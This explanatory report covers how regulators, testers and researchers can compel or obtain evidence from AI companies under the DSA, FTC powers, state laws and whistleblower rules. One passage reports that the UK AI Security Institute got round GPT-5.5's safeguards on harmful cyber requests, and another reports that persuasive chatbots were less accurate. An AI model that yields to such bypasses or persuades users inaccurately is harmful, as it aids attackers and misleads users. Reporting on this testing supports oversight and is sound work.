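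The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is unsettled how far the rules cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. For example, a teenager who asks ChatGPT to find a clinic is using a search engine, but she may not be using one if she then talks to it about her loneliness for three hours. They point out that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function.

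If the Commission accepts that argument, vetted researchers could ask for OpenAI's private records on distressed users without OpenAI's invitation. They would still need hospital records from elsewhere to learn what happened to those users. They also could not use the DSA to compare ChatGPT with Claude, because the Commission has not designated Claude.

The right to public data will be less useful for chatbots than for social networks, because ChatGPT answers each user privately, while anyone can read a public post on X. Researchers would have to ask ChatGPT thousands of questions themselves, and it is not yet clear how far Article 40 protects them if they automate this.

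### Public bodies with and without legal powers

| Body | Can it compel evidence from AI companies? | What it mainly produces |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act and the DSA | Investigations, orders and fines |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, on consumer protection and competition | Lawsuits, settlements and occasional studies |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Tests of models and original research |
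| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Tests of models and technical guidance |
| International AI Safety Report | No | A review of published evidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | A review of published evidence |

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and some of the best technical staff in any government, but it depends on companies to cooperate. In April 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and within six hours found a way round the model's safeguards that worked on every harmful cyber request it tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that the institute could not properly test the final version before release, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release until the institute could test it.

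In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, the institute's staff and university colleagues had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. Techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers needed no legal powers for this, because they could recruit the public and run the models themselves. But they could not have learned from the experiment how often chatbots persuade people like this in everyday use.

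The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar testing. In April 2026 the department was about to install Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the center's director. It changed its mind during his onboarding, according to a Daily Signal report cited by Transformer, and reportedly chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall may be well qualified, but the reversal suggests that the director has little protection against political pressure.

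The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can force companies to hand over documents and executives to testify. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked but its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. A company might respond by testing more carefully or by making fewer claims.

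The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure the effects of companion chatbots on children. Evaluators invited by a company cannot compel such answers. But these studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It must also keep most of what it collects confidential, and it deals with harm to consumers, such as deception, rather than harm to others, such as illustrators who lose work to image generators.

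Political pressure affects these powerful bodies too. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, leaving Republicans in sole control. Albert expects the European Commission to enforce the rules on systemic risk cautiously because American companies and officials are likely to retaliate. In January 2026 US House Republicans published the Commission's decision against X, which they had obtained by subpoena, and presented it as proof of secret censorship. Marsh and Seiling reply that the part on data access covers publicly visible posts, which X already sells for $5,000 a month or more.

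The two international panels have no legal powers. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contribute to the International AI Safety Report. Its 2026 edition covers jobs and human autonomy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. Both panels can tell governments where the evidence is strong and where it is missing, and they are harder for any one company to influence.

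But a panel that reviews published research misses whatever goes unpublished. In the earlier example, a company publishes 18 of its 20 welcome studies but only six of its 20 unwelcome ones. A panel that read all 24 published studies would find 75% of them favourable, although only 50% of the full 40 are. The panel could warn readers about this bias but could not demand the 16 unpublished studies.

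### Researchers and employees who act without permission

A journalist who tests whether a chatbot will coach a suicidal teenager may break the company's terms of service. The company can close her account or sue her. In the United States, it might also accuse her of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or of violating copyright law by circumventing its technical protections. Such cases may often fail, but a freelancer could go bankrupt defending one. Marsh and Seiling describe X as especially aggressive in suing researchers, and say that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021.

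People who test AI systems for harms have only partial legal protection in the United States. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected an exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harms.

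In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith, protect users' privacy and disclose dangerous flaws responsibly. The EU code includes a similar promise, but for evaluators who have been given access by a signatory. A law could extend this protection to anyone who follows the same rules, so that companies could not choose which critics to protect. The law would need limits, because a criminal who got around a model's safeguards could also claim to be a researcher.

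SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees for reporting a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. This protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety incidents. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects people who report dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

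An economist who reveals that her company has shelved a study of job losses would get little help from any of these laws. She would not be reporting a catastrophe, and the company would usually have broken no law by keeping the study private.

### Work, health and public debate

The laws support only part of some critics' claim that governments require outside review mainly for catastrophic risks and leave slower effects on society to voluntary research.

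| Effect | What companies must do | Must an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Assess the risk under the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Usually, for signatories of the EU code; no, under the state laws |
| Bias in hiring | Obtain a yearly audit if they use automated hiring tools in New York City | Yes |
| Mental health | Assess the risk if the DSA's strictest rules apply; follow safety rules for companion chatbots in California | Yes under the DSA; no in California |
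| Elections and public debate | Assess the risk if the DSA's strictest rules apply | Yes |
| Employment | Nothing specific | No |

California and New York do not require outside review even of catastrophic risks. The EU's Digital Services Act does require outside review of risks to mental health and elections, although the auditors have mostly checked paperwork. New York City has required independent bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers there in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

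Lawmakers have also removed outside checks from a bill before passing it. An early version of California's 2025 law on companion chatbots would have required independent audits. The final version instead requires companies to report, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services. These reports would not show whether anyone got help, and a high number could mean either that a chatbot is good at noticing distress or that it has many distressed users.

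The claim is strongest for employment, because none of these laws requires an AI company to study whether its products are putting people out of work, or to share the records that would help someone else find out. New York State asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, but it doesn't ask firms that only stop hiring trainees. Most of the evidence so far points to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

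Statistics offices may already have the power to demand the customer lists they would need to link AI use to hiring, instead of waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to offer them. British law lets the Office for National Statistics require larger companies to provide data it needs, and since late 2024 EU law has let statistics offices request privately held data when they cannot easily get it elsewhere. AI companies might challenge such a request in court, because they regard the lists as secret. But statisticians already hold confidential figures on sales, wages and profits from thousands of firms, and can face prosecution if they leak them.
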